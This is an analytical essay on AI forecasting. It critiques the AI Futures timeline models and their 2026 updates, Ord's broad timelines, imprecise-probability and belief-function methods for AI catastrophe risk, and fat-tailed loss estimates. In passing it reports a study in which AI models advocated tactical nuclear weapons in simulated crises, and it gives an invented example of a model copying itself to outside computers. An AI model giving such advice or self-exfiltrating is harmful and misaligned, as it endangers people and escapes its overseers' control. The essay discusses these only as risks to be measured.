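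The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the curve reaches Lifland's threshold in 37 months if the horizon starts at 15 minutes, and in 45 months if it starts at 15 nanoseconds, which would make AI useless for any task. The same change adds more than 13 years on the exponential curve. Someone who tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation still got a most likely date in 2026.

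The 15-nanosecond input was only a test value, but it shows that the early dates came largely from the assumed curve and that the data the forecasters presented as their starting point had little influence. The critic also found that the model included no uncertainty in either the starting horizon or the 10%, although small changes to the 10% move the date a great deal.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted parts of it, but he still disagreed about method. He agreed to remove one argument for the curve, about companies releasing models sooner after training, because if anything it supported the opposite conclusion. A revised version treated the 10% as uncertain. The main defence of the curve is that if some future AI beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, so the trend must eventually bend upwards. This is a reasonable argument for a bend at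 some point, but it gives no reason to think that the bend has begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the date depends on both.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's next attempt, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which is also as good as the best people at choosing research directions and experiments, a skill called research taste. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

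The model estimates when the first milestone will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of calendar time. A forecaster supplies the horizon that an automated coder would need. The model then projects computing power, staff and software improvements, including the help AI gives its own developers, until effective compute reaches the required level. Forecast progress can therefore slow when chips or money run short and speed up when AI takes over more of the research.

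Some inputs, such as the recent trend in horizons, are informed by past measurements. Others are what the authors call intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, wondered whether an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. The bend in the curve is another guess with large effects. Replacing the bending curve with a plain exponential, with his other inputs unchanged, moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months brought it back to 2030.

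A Monte Carlo simulation of the model produces a distribution of dates. Some of the inputs are correlated, so simulations in which AI learns to code quickly also tend to be ones in which it gains research taste quickly. In 17% of all simulations, AI's self-improvement feeds on itself at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* model. The share is 35% among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Someone planning for an early superhuman coder should therefore also expect less time between its arrival and much more powerful AI.

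### What a model's own interval leaves out

With middle values for every input, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031. The authors traced the five years to these changes:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs, mostly the growth of horizons | About 1 year later |
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | About 2 years later |
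| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |

The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. The model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's help with research. The forecast has shifted by a little over three years from the September 2028 date given by the old model's exponential version. The forecasters say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence about AI did.

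A simulation covers uncertainty about the inputs to one model, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Lifland therefore adjusted his results by hand. With his inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and limits in the model and for a possible shortage of training data. The median moved by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years, because a wrong model could give dates that are decades too early.

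These figures did not come from a formula. As evidence, Lifland cited having done the same with the older model, when he moved its date from December 2028 to 2030 and later came to think 2030 was better. That is one case, and he judged it by another of his own models. Kokotajlo moved his dates back by only a year and widened the forecast on both sides, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

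### Three updates in 2026

By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these forecasts:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
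| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use the same model. Their early dates differ by six months or less, while their late dates differ by 40 years. All three also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so the late tail should be even longer for anyone who expects a treaty or a pause.

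In the same update the authors admitted "huge weaknesses" in time horizons as an anchor. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagree strongly about the bend in the curve, which was the critic's complaint. Their new favourite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle values were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

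$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

| Input changed | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
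| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The required level, which is the hardest thing to know about time horizons, makes only four months' difference here. Today's uplift matters far more, and researchers can measure it, though they have not yet done so well. The uplift figure of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably missed people who thought AI would help them. The figure of 4 comes from employees' own reports, and an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

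A third anchor is revenue. In December the leading AI companies' revenue was running at about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder either. All three anchors gave similar dates in August, which the authors found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

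### Evidence that the model had nearly ruled out

On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, after 11 weeks with its internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup was about 2 times, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI, also with great uncertainty.

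*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution had put the probability of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

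Simple extrapolations dated the superhuman researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulations that matched an acceleration of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring them to match an estimate of 1.2 for May made the date later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

Keeping only the matching simulations is the right way to learn from evidence if the model is sound. But a result that had a probability under 4% in the model is also a reason to doubt the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone had thought an alternative model had a 10% chance of being right, and that this acceleration had a 40% probability under that alternative. By Bayes' rule, the alternative's chance of being right would now rise to about 53%. It might imply an earlier or a later date, and the surviving simulations cannot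 show which. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

The evidence is also hard to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news article, reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence before publication. METR also warned that the scores measure easily checked tasks and could overstate real progress, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both could be right, because spending also goes to things other than training compute.

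The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and said that a plan is bad if it fails either when AI arrives in 2027 or when it arrives later.

### Ord's broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people are mistaken to argue over whether AI timelines are short or long. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his forecast for when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

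Ord gives two reasons for such a wide spread. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, so a narrow forecast requires great confidence that one's own side sees more clearly than the others. Forecasters whom people quote for a single year also often have wide distributions themselves. He cites a forecast by Kokotajlo for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The most likely year was 2028, but the forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated that this implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

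Ord argues that anyone who heard "four years" would take it to mean between three and five, and would miss nearly all of the uncertainty in the forecast. If a named year passes without incident, the public may also dismiss everyone who worried about AI.

Kokotajlo is a weaker example now. His August interval for an automated coder covered little more than three years, and although that is an earlier milestone, he has since moved his dates for the later ones closer too. The argument from disagreement is stronger, since Naam and Kokotajlo drew opposite conclusions from the evidence in the same month, but it doesn't settle how much weight each of them deserves.

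One reader objected that Ord's definition combines events that could be years apart. AI might double the rate of progress well before or well after it could take over, so each event needs its own distribution. People preparing for mass unemployment may have a different deadline from people preparing for a loss of control.

Ord concludes that governments should prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He also concludes that people should keep starting projects that take years, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project might lose a fifth of its expected value, or half on a more pessimistic view. If the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a shorter alternative, its expected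 value would still be five times as high after losing half.

One respondent accepted the wide distribution but drew the opposite lesson, that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, should still concentrate on early arrival, partly because such work usually does little harm if AI comes late. Another reader doubted that it does so little harm, because AI companies also cite early arrival as a reason to reach the frontier and advance it. Ord proposes dividing the labour, with some people preparing for AI to arrive in each plausible period. His calculation and the first respondent's advice conflict less than they appear to, since few people have a long project that is ten times better than what they could do this year.

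### How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasts have moved earlier over the past five or six years. Within five years, the average expected time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. By December 2025, a combined forecast from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 put the date for even odds at 2047 or 2116, depending on the wording of the question, so part of the gap between sources comes from differences in their questions.

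Forecasters who expect their dates to keep getting earlier should move them at once. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that they reacted too slowly, although a single large surprise, such as the success of language models, could also cause such a run. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both ways. A few years ago, his median for AI able to do nearly all remote jobs was 2027. It was later by the time he helped to write *AI 2027*, and his dates then moved earlier during 2026.

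*AI 2027* made enough measurable predictions for Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) to grade their scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the scenario's rapid takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They revised the estimate to about 75% in July and to 70% to 90% by August. In November they judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the scenario, but this measures the acceleration of progress, which can be ahead of a forecast even when progress itself is behind.

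The November result also surprised people outside the group. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors, but the largest error found since then was a reason to move them earlier.

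None of this tests the wide intervals themselves. Every 80% interval that Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected in a 2023 summary of leading forecasts was at least 50 years wide, so decades must pass before anyone can count how many contained the true date. Of the three August forecasts for an automated coder, Kokotajlo's interval will have missed if none exists by April 2030, but the same test of Lifland's must wait until October 2070.

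## Giving a range instead of a single probability

Some analysts doubt that the evidence about AI supports any single set of probabilities, whether for dates or for catastrophe, so they report a range instead, such as 1% to 64%. Philosophers disagree about whether a fully rational person could do this.

### What the two limits mean

A probability range summarises a set of probability assignments. The analyst keeps every assignment that the evidence does not rule out. If $S$ is that set, the limits for an event $A$ are

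$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in S}\,p(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in S}\,p(A).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probability functions to a committee whose members each assign an exact probability to every claim. A range of 1% to 64% means that the least worried member says 1% and the most worried says 64%.

A set of probability distributions contains information that the upper and lower limits on each probability leave out. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. The two add up to 2/3 in every distribution in the set, but the ranges alone don't show this.

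A set of probabilities can also preserve agreement that averaging loses. Suppose one adviser gives each of two steps towards catastrophe a probability of 1/3, another gives each step 2/3, and both think the steps are independent. Averaging their views gives each step a probability of 1/2 and both steps together 5/18, or 28%, where independence would require 25%. The average therefore links the steps, although neither adviser does. That link is correct for someone who is unsure which adviser to believe, as it was with the optimist and the pessimist, but it misrepresents what the advisers agree on. A range puts the probability of both steps between 1/9 and 4/9 and keeps the independence.

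Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory, were most interested in ranges given by people who have thought a question through and still have no exact probability, because the evidence doesn't support one. They distinguished this from cases where a correct probability exists but nobody knows it, or where a person has an exact opinion but cannot put it into words.

### Is a distribution over the probability enough?

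Defenders of ranges often use an example with two coins. Someone has seen the first coin tossed a hundred times, with about half the tosses landing heads, and has never seen the second coin tossed. If they give a single probability of heads, it is 50% for both coins, which hides how much more evidence they have about the first. With ranges, they can give exactly 50% for the first coin and 0 to 100% for the second.

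Supporters of single probabilities reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes the probability of heads. Suppose a person starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. One head from the untested coin raises the probability of another head from 50% to 67%. If the tested coin has landed heads 50 times in 100, one more head raises its probability only to 50.5%. A distribution over the bias therefore reflects how much evidence there is, even though its mean before the extra toss is 50% for both coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that the difference does not justify preferring to bet on the tested coin, since the two bets still have the same expected value.

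The harder problem for a distribution is how to choose its weights. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler about a quantity that people can describe in two equivalent ways. In an invented example about AI, a forecaster knows only that a research problem will take between 2 and 10 years. If every duration is equally likely, the chance of a solution within 5 years is 37.5%. The forecaster could also describe the same range as a speed of between a tenth and a half of the problem per year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance is 75%. Treating all the possibilities equally therefore gives two answers, and the evidence doesn't favour either. A range that includes both at least shows that choosing one would be arbitrary.

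### How ranges grow along a chain

Suppose an analyst gives each of six steps a probability between 40% and 80%, given the steps before it. The probability that all six happen is then between 0.4% (0.4⁶) and 26% (0.8⁶), so a twofold uncertainty in each step becomes a 64-fold uncertainty in the result. Setting one step at exactly 60% narrows the range only to between 0.6% and 20%.

A Monte Carlo simulation of the same chain gives a much narrower range. If each step's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%, and each is drawn independently, the 80% interval for the total is roughly 2% to 8%, because high draws on some steps offset low draws on others. This narrower range is justified only if the analyst has grounds for weighting the values equally and treating the steps as independent. If one unknown fact affects every step, the steps may all be near 40% or all near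 80%, and the ends of the wide range become realistic.

Readers often take the middle of a range as the analyst's best guess. The midpoint of 0.4% to 26% is about 13%, but multiplying the midpoints of the six steps gives 4.7%. The analyst gave only a range, so neither number is the analyst's estimate.

The range gets even wider if experts estimate each step separately without assuming the earlier ones. For two events with known probabilities and an unknown connection,

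$$\max\{0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\}\;\le\; P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\{P(A),P(B)\}.$$

If two steps each have a 60% probability, the probability that both happen could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how the steps are related. For six such steps, the range is 0 to 60%, which is almost no information. Carlsmith avoided this problem by asking for the probability of each step conditional on the earlier ones happening.

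When the unknown is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, analysts can use a probability box, a pair of cumulative curves that give the highest and lowest probability that the quantity is below each value. For example, in the August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder, Lifland's median was January 2030 and Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030. A box drawn around their curves would put the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 between 50% and nearly 90%, and the 90th percentile anywhere from April 2030 to October 2070. The box allows any curve that fits between the two, including ones that neither forecaster holds.

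### A die with three unseen sides

Another way to report ignorance starts from the evidence for and against a claim. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends this approach to policymakers. His main example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen that one side has a star and two are blank, but has not seen the other three.

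One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next roll shows a star. But only one side out of six definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides definitely have no star, leaving four that could, so a star remains possible to degree 4/6, which he calls plausibility. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed this way of measuring evidence in the 1960s and 1970s.

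Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet $[C, N, I]$, for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to one, and

$$\text{belief}=C,\qquad \text{plausibility}=C+I=1-N.$$

The die gives $[1/6,\,2/6,\,3/6]$. The true chance of a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6, so in this case belief and plausibility are also the lower and upper limits of a probability range. Lohn warns that treating them as limits stops being reliable when an analyst combines conflicting sources.

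He argues that AI risk comes mostly from unknown possibilities. In one study he cites, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The study measured that frequency, but we still don't know how real crises will develop or how far people would defer to an AI's advice.

### Combining two experts

To show how testimony combines, Lohn uses two witnesses from the board game Clue. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. They can't both be right, which rules out the 60% chance that both are reliable. That leaves a 20% chance that only Peacock is reliable, a 15% chance that only Scarlett is, and a 5% chance that neither is.

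Dempster's rule discards the impossible case and scales up the other cases until they total 100%. Belief in Mustard's guilt becomes 50%, belief in Plum's becomes 37.5%, and the remaining 12.5% is ignorance. Yager's rule instead moves the impossible case's 60% to ignorance, so belief in Mustard's guilt stays at 20%.

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of an AI catastrophe. If each is certain that the rest of the probability belongs to "no catastrophe", their triplets are $[0.15, 0.85, 0]$ and $[0.2, 0.8, 0]$. The calculation goes as follows:

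1. Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
2. Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule divides the 0.03 by 1 − 0.29, which gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule leaves belief at 0.03 and counts the conflict as ignorance, so plausibility is 0.32.

The experts may instead have meant that they have some evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and a lot of ignorance. Or the analyst might trust each of them only 30%, which multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and turns the rest into ignorance. The same two answers can then lead to any of these results:

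| Reading of the 15% and 20% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As in the two rows above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As in the two rows above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

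Belief in catastrophe varies by a factor of ten across the table. It rises when the analyst trusts the experts less, because lower trust weakens their strong case against catastrophe more than their weak case for it.

The 4.2% is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule treats anything under 50% as evidence against catastrophe, and adds the second expert's evidence to the first's. Lohn notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer, but it does so only if the starting probability is 50%. Suppose both experts had started from 1%, and independent evidence had moved one to 15% and the other to 20%. Combining their evidence would give 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell whether their agreement should lower or raise the estimate.

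Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. When the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of the corresponding entries in their triplets. With 30% reliability, it gives $[0.052, 0.248, 0.7]$, which is between the two experts' estimates. Since most people who estimate AI risk draw on the same few arguments, logarithmic pooling is usually more suitable.

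### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn's most striking claim is that one probability can conceal very different judgements. He converts a triplet with the formula

$$p=\frac{C}{C+N},$$

so both $[0.25, 0.75, 0]$ and $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$ give 25%. Somebody with the first triplet has strong evidence against catastrophe, while somebody with the second has almost no evidence either way.

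The general point is right, but the formula is hard to defend. It ignores $I$ completely, and so assumes that everything an expert doesn't know would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same proportion as the little that the expert does know. For the die, that means three unseen sides that resemble the three visible ones. For the second triplet, it means letting 0.4% of the evidence settle the other 99.6%. Lohn adds in a footnote that ignorance acts like a starting probability of 50%. But splitting the ignorance equally gives

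$$0.001+\tfrac12(0.996)=0.499,$$

which is twice the 25% he reports. The formula fails more obviously on $[0.2, 0, 0.8]$, which is one of his readings of an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe. It turns that triplet into a probability of 100%.

The same problem affects Lohn's use of the adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics began at about 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. He shows that the two groups could share a belief of 0.0005 in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it, with triplets of $[0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]$ and $[0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]$. Splitting the ignorance equally gives probabilities of 25% and 50%, which differ by a factor of two, not the factor of 250 he set out to explain. He also says the groups' stated reasons suggest different levels of belief. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so the shared belief is only a mathematical possibility.

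High plausibility can also be misread. Under $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$, the plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7%, and that of no catastrophe is 99.9%. Lohn expects large plausibility figures to motivate stronger policy, but a headline that quoted only the 99.7% would alarm people on the basis of almost no evidence.

Lohn acknowledges several other limitations. Different rules give different and sometimes paradoxical answers. Belief and plausibility still require experts to put numbers on things they can't know, and analysts have had far more practice estimating probabilities. He thinks triplets might prove more accurate if people find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the expert's claim. But his main aim is clearer communication. He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for the outcome and against it.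 Both of these added questions are useful even to someone who rejects all the arithmetic.

### Pearl's criticism

Lohn quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, as agreeing that belief and plausibility offer a rich language for describing evidence. The quotation is from the abstract of *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), but in the next sentence Pearl writes that the methods for integrating the evidence "cannot make use of this richness".

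Pearl interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that someone could prove it.

He illustrates the consequence with an example. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a coin to guess which, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he wins while the sandwich is unknown. Learning what was in the sandwich would raise his belief to 50%, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to find out, even though the answer could not change the chance of winning.

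Dempster's rule can also give a single probability when the evidence only supports a range. In another of Pearl's examples, one of three prisoners is guilty, with equal chances, and a jailer names prisoner 2 as innocent. Nobody knows how the jailer would choose between naming prisoner 2 and prisoner 3 if prisoner 1 were guilty. If he would name prisoner 2 with probability $q$, the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is $q/(1+q)$, which can range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 1/2, as if the analyst knew how the jailer chooses.

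Another objection to belief functions is that, as Pearl shows, they cannot represent some partial knowledge about conditional probabilities. For example, an analyst may know how likely catastrophe is under each of two theories of how AI systems learn, but not how likely each theory is. Practitioners usually work around this by encoding each "if" statement as a separate piece of evidence. If an outcome is 90% certain when a theory is true and 70% certain when it is false, its overall probability should be at least 70%. The workaround multiplies the two figures and gives 63%, while an ordinary probability range gives 70% to 90%.

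Shafer (1992) defended the theory with the cases he thinks it fits best, such as a witness who may be unreliable. That defence works for Mrs Peacock, who either saw the murder or did not. It is less clear what it means for a forecaster of AI catastrophe to be 30% reliable, because no expert has seen the future. Pearl suggested using belief functions to record evidence, then converting them into ordinary probabilities before making decisions. With a starting probability of 50%, his conversion turns $[0.001, 0.003, 0.996]$ into a probability of just under 50%.

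### Elga's two bets

Pearl's examples concern belief functions, but some critics object to using any range at all. The best-known argument is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which begins with the strongest case he can find for a range. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you are asked for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Any exact answer seems unjustified, even for someone with unlimited computing power, so a range such as 10% to 80% seems appealing.

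He then offers two bets on some claim, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. A person with an exact probability will always take at least one, because bet A has a negative expected value only if the probability is above 60%, and bet B only if it is below 40%. For a person whose range is 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. This person seems permitted to refuse each bet, so they may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

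Elga considers several ways the person could avoid refusing both bets. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. But somebody who objected to an exact probability should also object to an exact price for every bet. Or refusing bet A could narrow the range to between 60% and 80%, which would make bet B attractive. Elga compares this to becoming more confident of rain because one has put on a raincoat. The person could also plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga replies that bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not anyone offered bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

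Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a person with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not ruled out every decision rule for ranges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least one such rule does forbid refusing both bets, as Elga has acknowledged in an erratum, but it gives counterintuitive results in other cases. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, instead treats an imprecise probability as a case of vagueness, like the boundary of "tall". This also helps with the problem that limits of exactly 10% and 80% look no better supported than an exact 45%.

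Elga also accepted a correction from Sarah Moss. He had said that people who bet by the midpoint of their range behave as if they had exact probabilities, and she showed that they may not. For example, suppose exactly one of three theories is true and somebody gives each a range of 0 to 100%. The midpoints are 50% each, so they add up to 150%, but exact probabilities would have to add up to 100%.

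The two bets show that ranges can lead to worse decisions, but they don't supply the missing evidence about the stranger's bag. The encyclopedia adds that a similar argument would prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. In practice, a government that knows it will face two linked decisions about AI can avoid most of the problem by considering them together.

### When evidence widens a range

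The philosopher Roger White argues against ranges with a case in which learning something seems to make a person know less. Suppose somebody puts the probability of a claim about AI between 1% and 64%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true paints over the heads and tails markings on a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up. The person must now judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

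Before looking, it was 50%. If the claim's probability is $x$, then after looking it is

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{claim up})=\frac{\tfrac12x}{\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)}=x.$$

The probability of heads has therefore widened from exactly 50% to between 1% and 64%. If the denial had landed face up, the range would have been 36% to 99%. Philosophers call this widening dilation. It is most extreme for somebody who knows nothing about the claim, because the range for heads then becomes 0 to 100% whichever side lands up. White objects that if people know their range will be 0 to 100% whatever they see, it should be 0 to 100% already, which seems absurd for a fair coin.

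James Joyce and other defenders answer by looking at the individual committee members. A member nearly sure that the claim is true should treat seeing it face up as strong evidence of heads, and one nearly sure that it is false should treat it as strong evidence of tails. The toss is irrelevant only to a member at exactly 50%. Each member is reasoning correctly, and each one's average expectation before the toss was 50%. Members also reach different conclusions depending on the result, so the committee learns something different from each result even when the limits of the range are the same.

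This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but free information can still make the expected outcome of a decision worse for someone who uses a range, which never happens to someone with exact probabilities. Dilation also shows that the width of a range is an unreliable measure of how much evidence someone has, since the original 50% for the coin was narrow only because the coin is symmetrical.

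A related problem affects people who claim to know nothing. If their range for AI catastrophe is 0 to 100%, it will still be 0 to 100% after any ordinary evidence, because some committee members start so close to each extreme that the evidence barely moves them. A range of 1% to 64% can change. Evidence that is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't moves the range to between 4% and 88%, which is wider than before. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely moves it to between 91% and 99.9%. Walley accepted that people who start in complete ignorance cannot learn. Others conclude that nobody should start there, which for AI risk means ruling out at least some low and some high probabilities before asking for more evidence.

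### What a reader learns from each

Readers can infer from a single probability how the analyst would act, because it implies a fair price for a bet and lets them rank this risk against others. A single probability also makes the analyst's mistakes easier to detect. Someone who makes many forecasts of 10% will look bad if a third of the events happen, but someone who always says "1% to 64%" can almost never be shown to be wrong. A distribution over the probability also indicates how far the estimate may move when new evidence arrives.

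A range shows which conclusions hold across the choices that the evidence cannot settle. Three ways of weighting the theories behind the 10% estimate of existential catastrophe gave totals of about 7%, 10% and 16%. All three are above 5%, but only one is above 12%. Someone who had seen only the 10% estimate would have thought it settled that the risk was above 5% and below 12%. The benefit of a range depends on the analyst listing the weightings it includes, since 7% to 16% means little to a reader who does not know that a fourth weighting was left out.

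Separate figures for the evidence for and against an outcome can show differences that a single probability or a range may not. Suppose two companies each report a 2% chance that their newest model could copy itself to outside computers. One has spent months trying to make its model do so and has always failed. The other has run no tests and took the figure from an industry survey. Their probabilities are identical, and even their ranges might be similar if both companies took the limits from the same survey. Their figures for the evidence against self-copying would differ, because only the first company has tested for it.

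## Estimating how bad it could be

The probability of an event, whether given as a single number or a range, doesn't measure how much harm the event would do. Two companies each reported a 2% chance of self-copying, but at one the copy might take a few engineers a weekend to deal with, while at the other it might shut down a hospital network. The size of the loss therefore needs its own distribution. For catastrophes, the upper tail is the hardest part to estimate, with the fewest past cases and the most lives or money at stake.

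### Power-law tails and expected shortfall

Analysts often describe a fat tail with a power law. If $L$ is the loss from one incident and $m$ is the smallest loss the rule covers, the chance that the loss exceeds some amount $x$ is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad x \ge m.$$

The tail exponent, $\alpha$, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If $\alpha$ is 2, multiplying the amount by ten makes a loss above it a hundred times less likely. If $\alpha$ is 1, it becomes only ten times less likely. The average loss is

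$$\bar L = \frac{\alpha\, m}{\alpha - 1} \quad \text{if } \alpha > 1,$$

and it is infinite if $\alpha$ is 1 or less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $m$ is $1 million. An exponent of 1.1 gives an average loss of $11 million, and an exponent of 1.05 gives $21 million. At an exponent of 1, each tenfold band of losses ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on) adds the same $2.3 million to the average, so the average is infinite if losses have no upper limit. Real losses must have a limit, but the average then depends on what that limit is.

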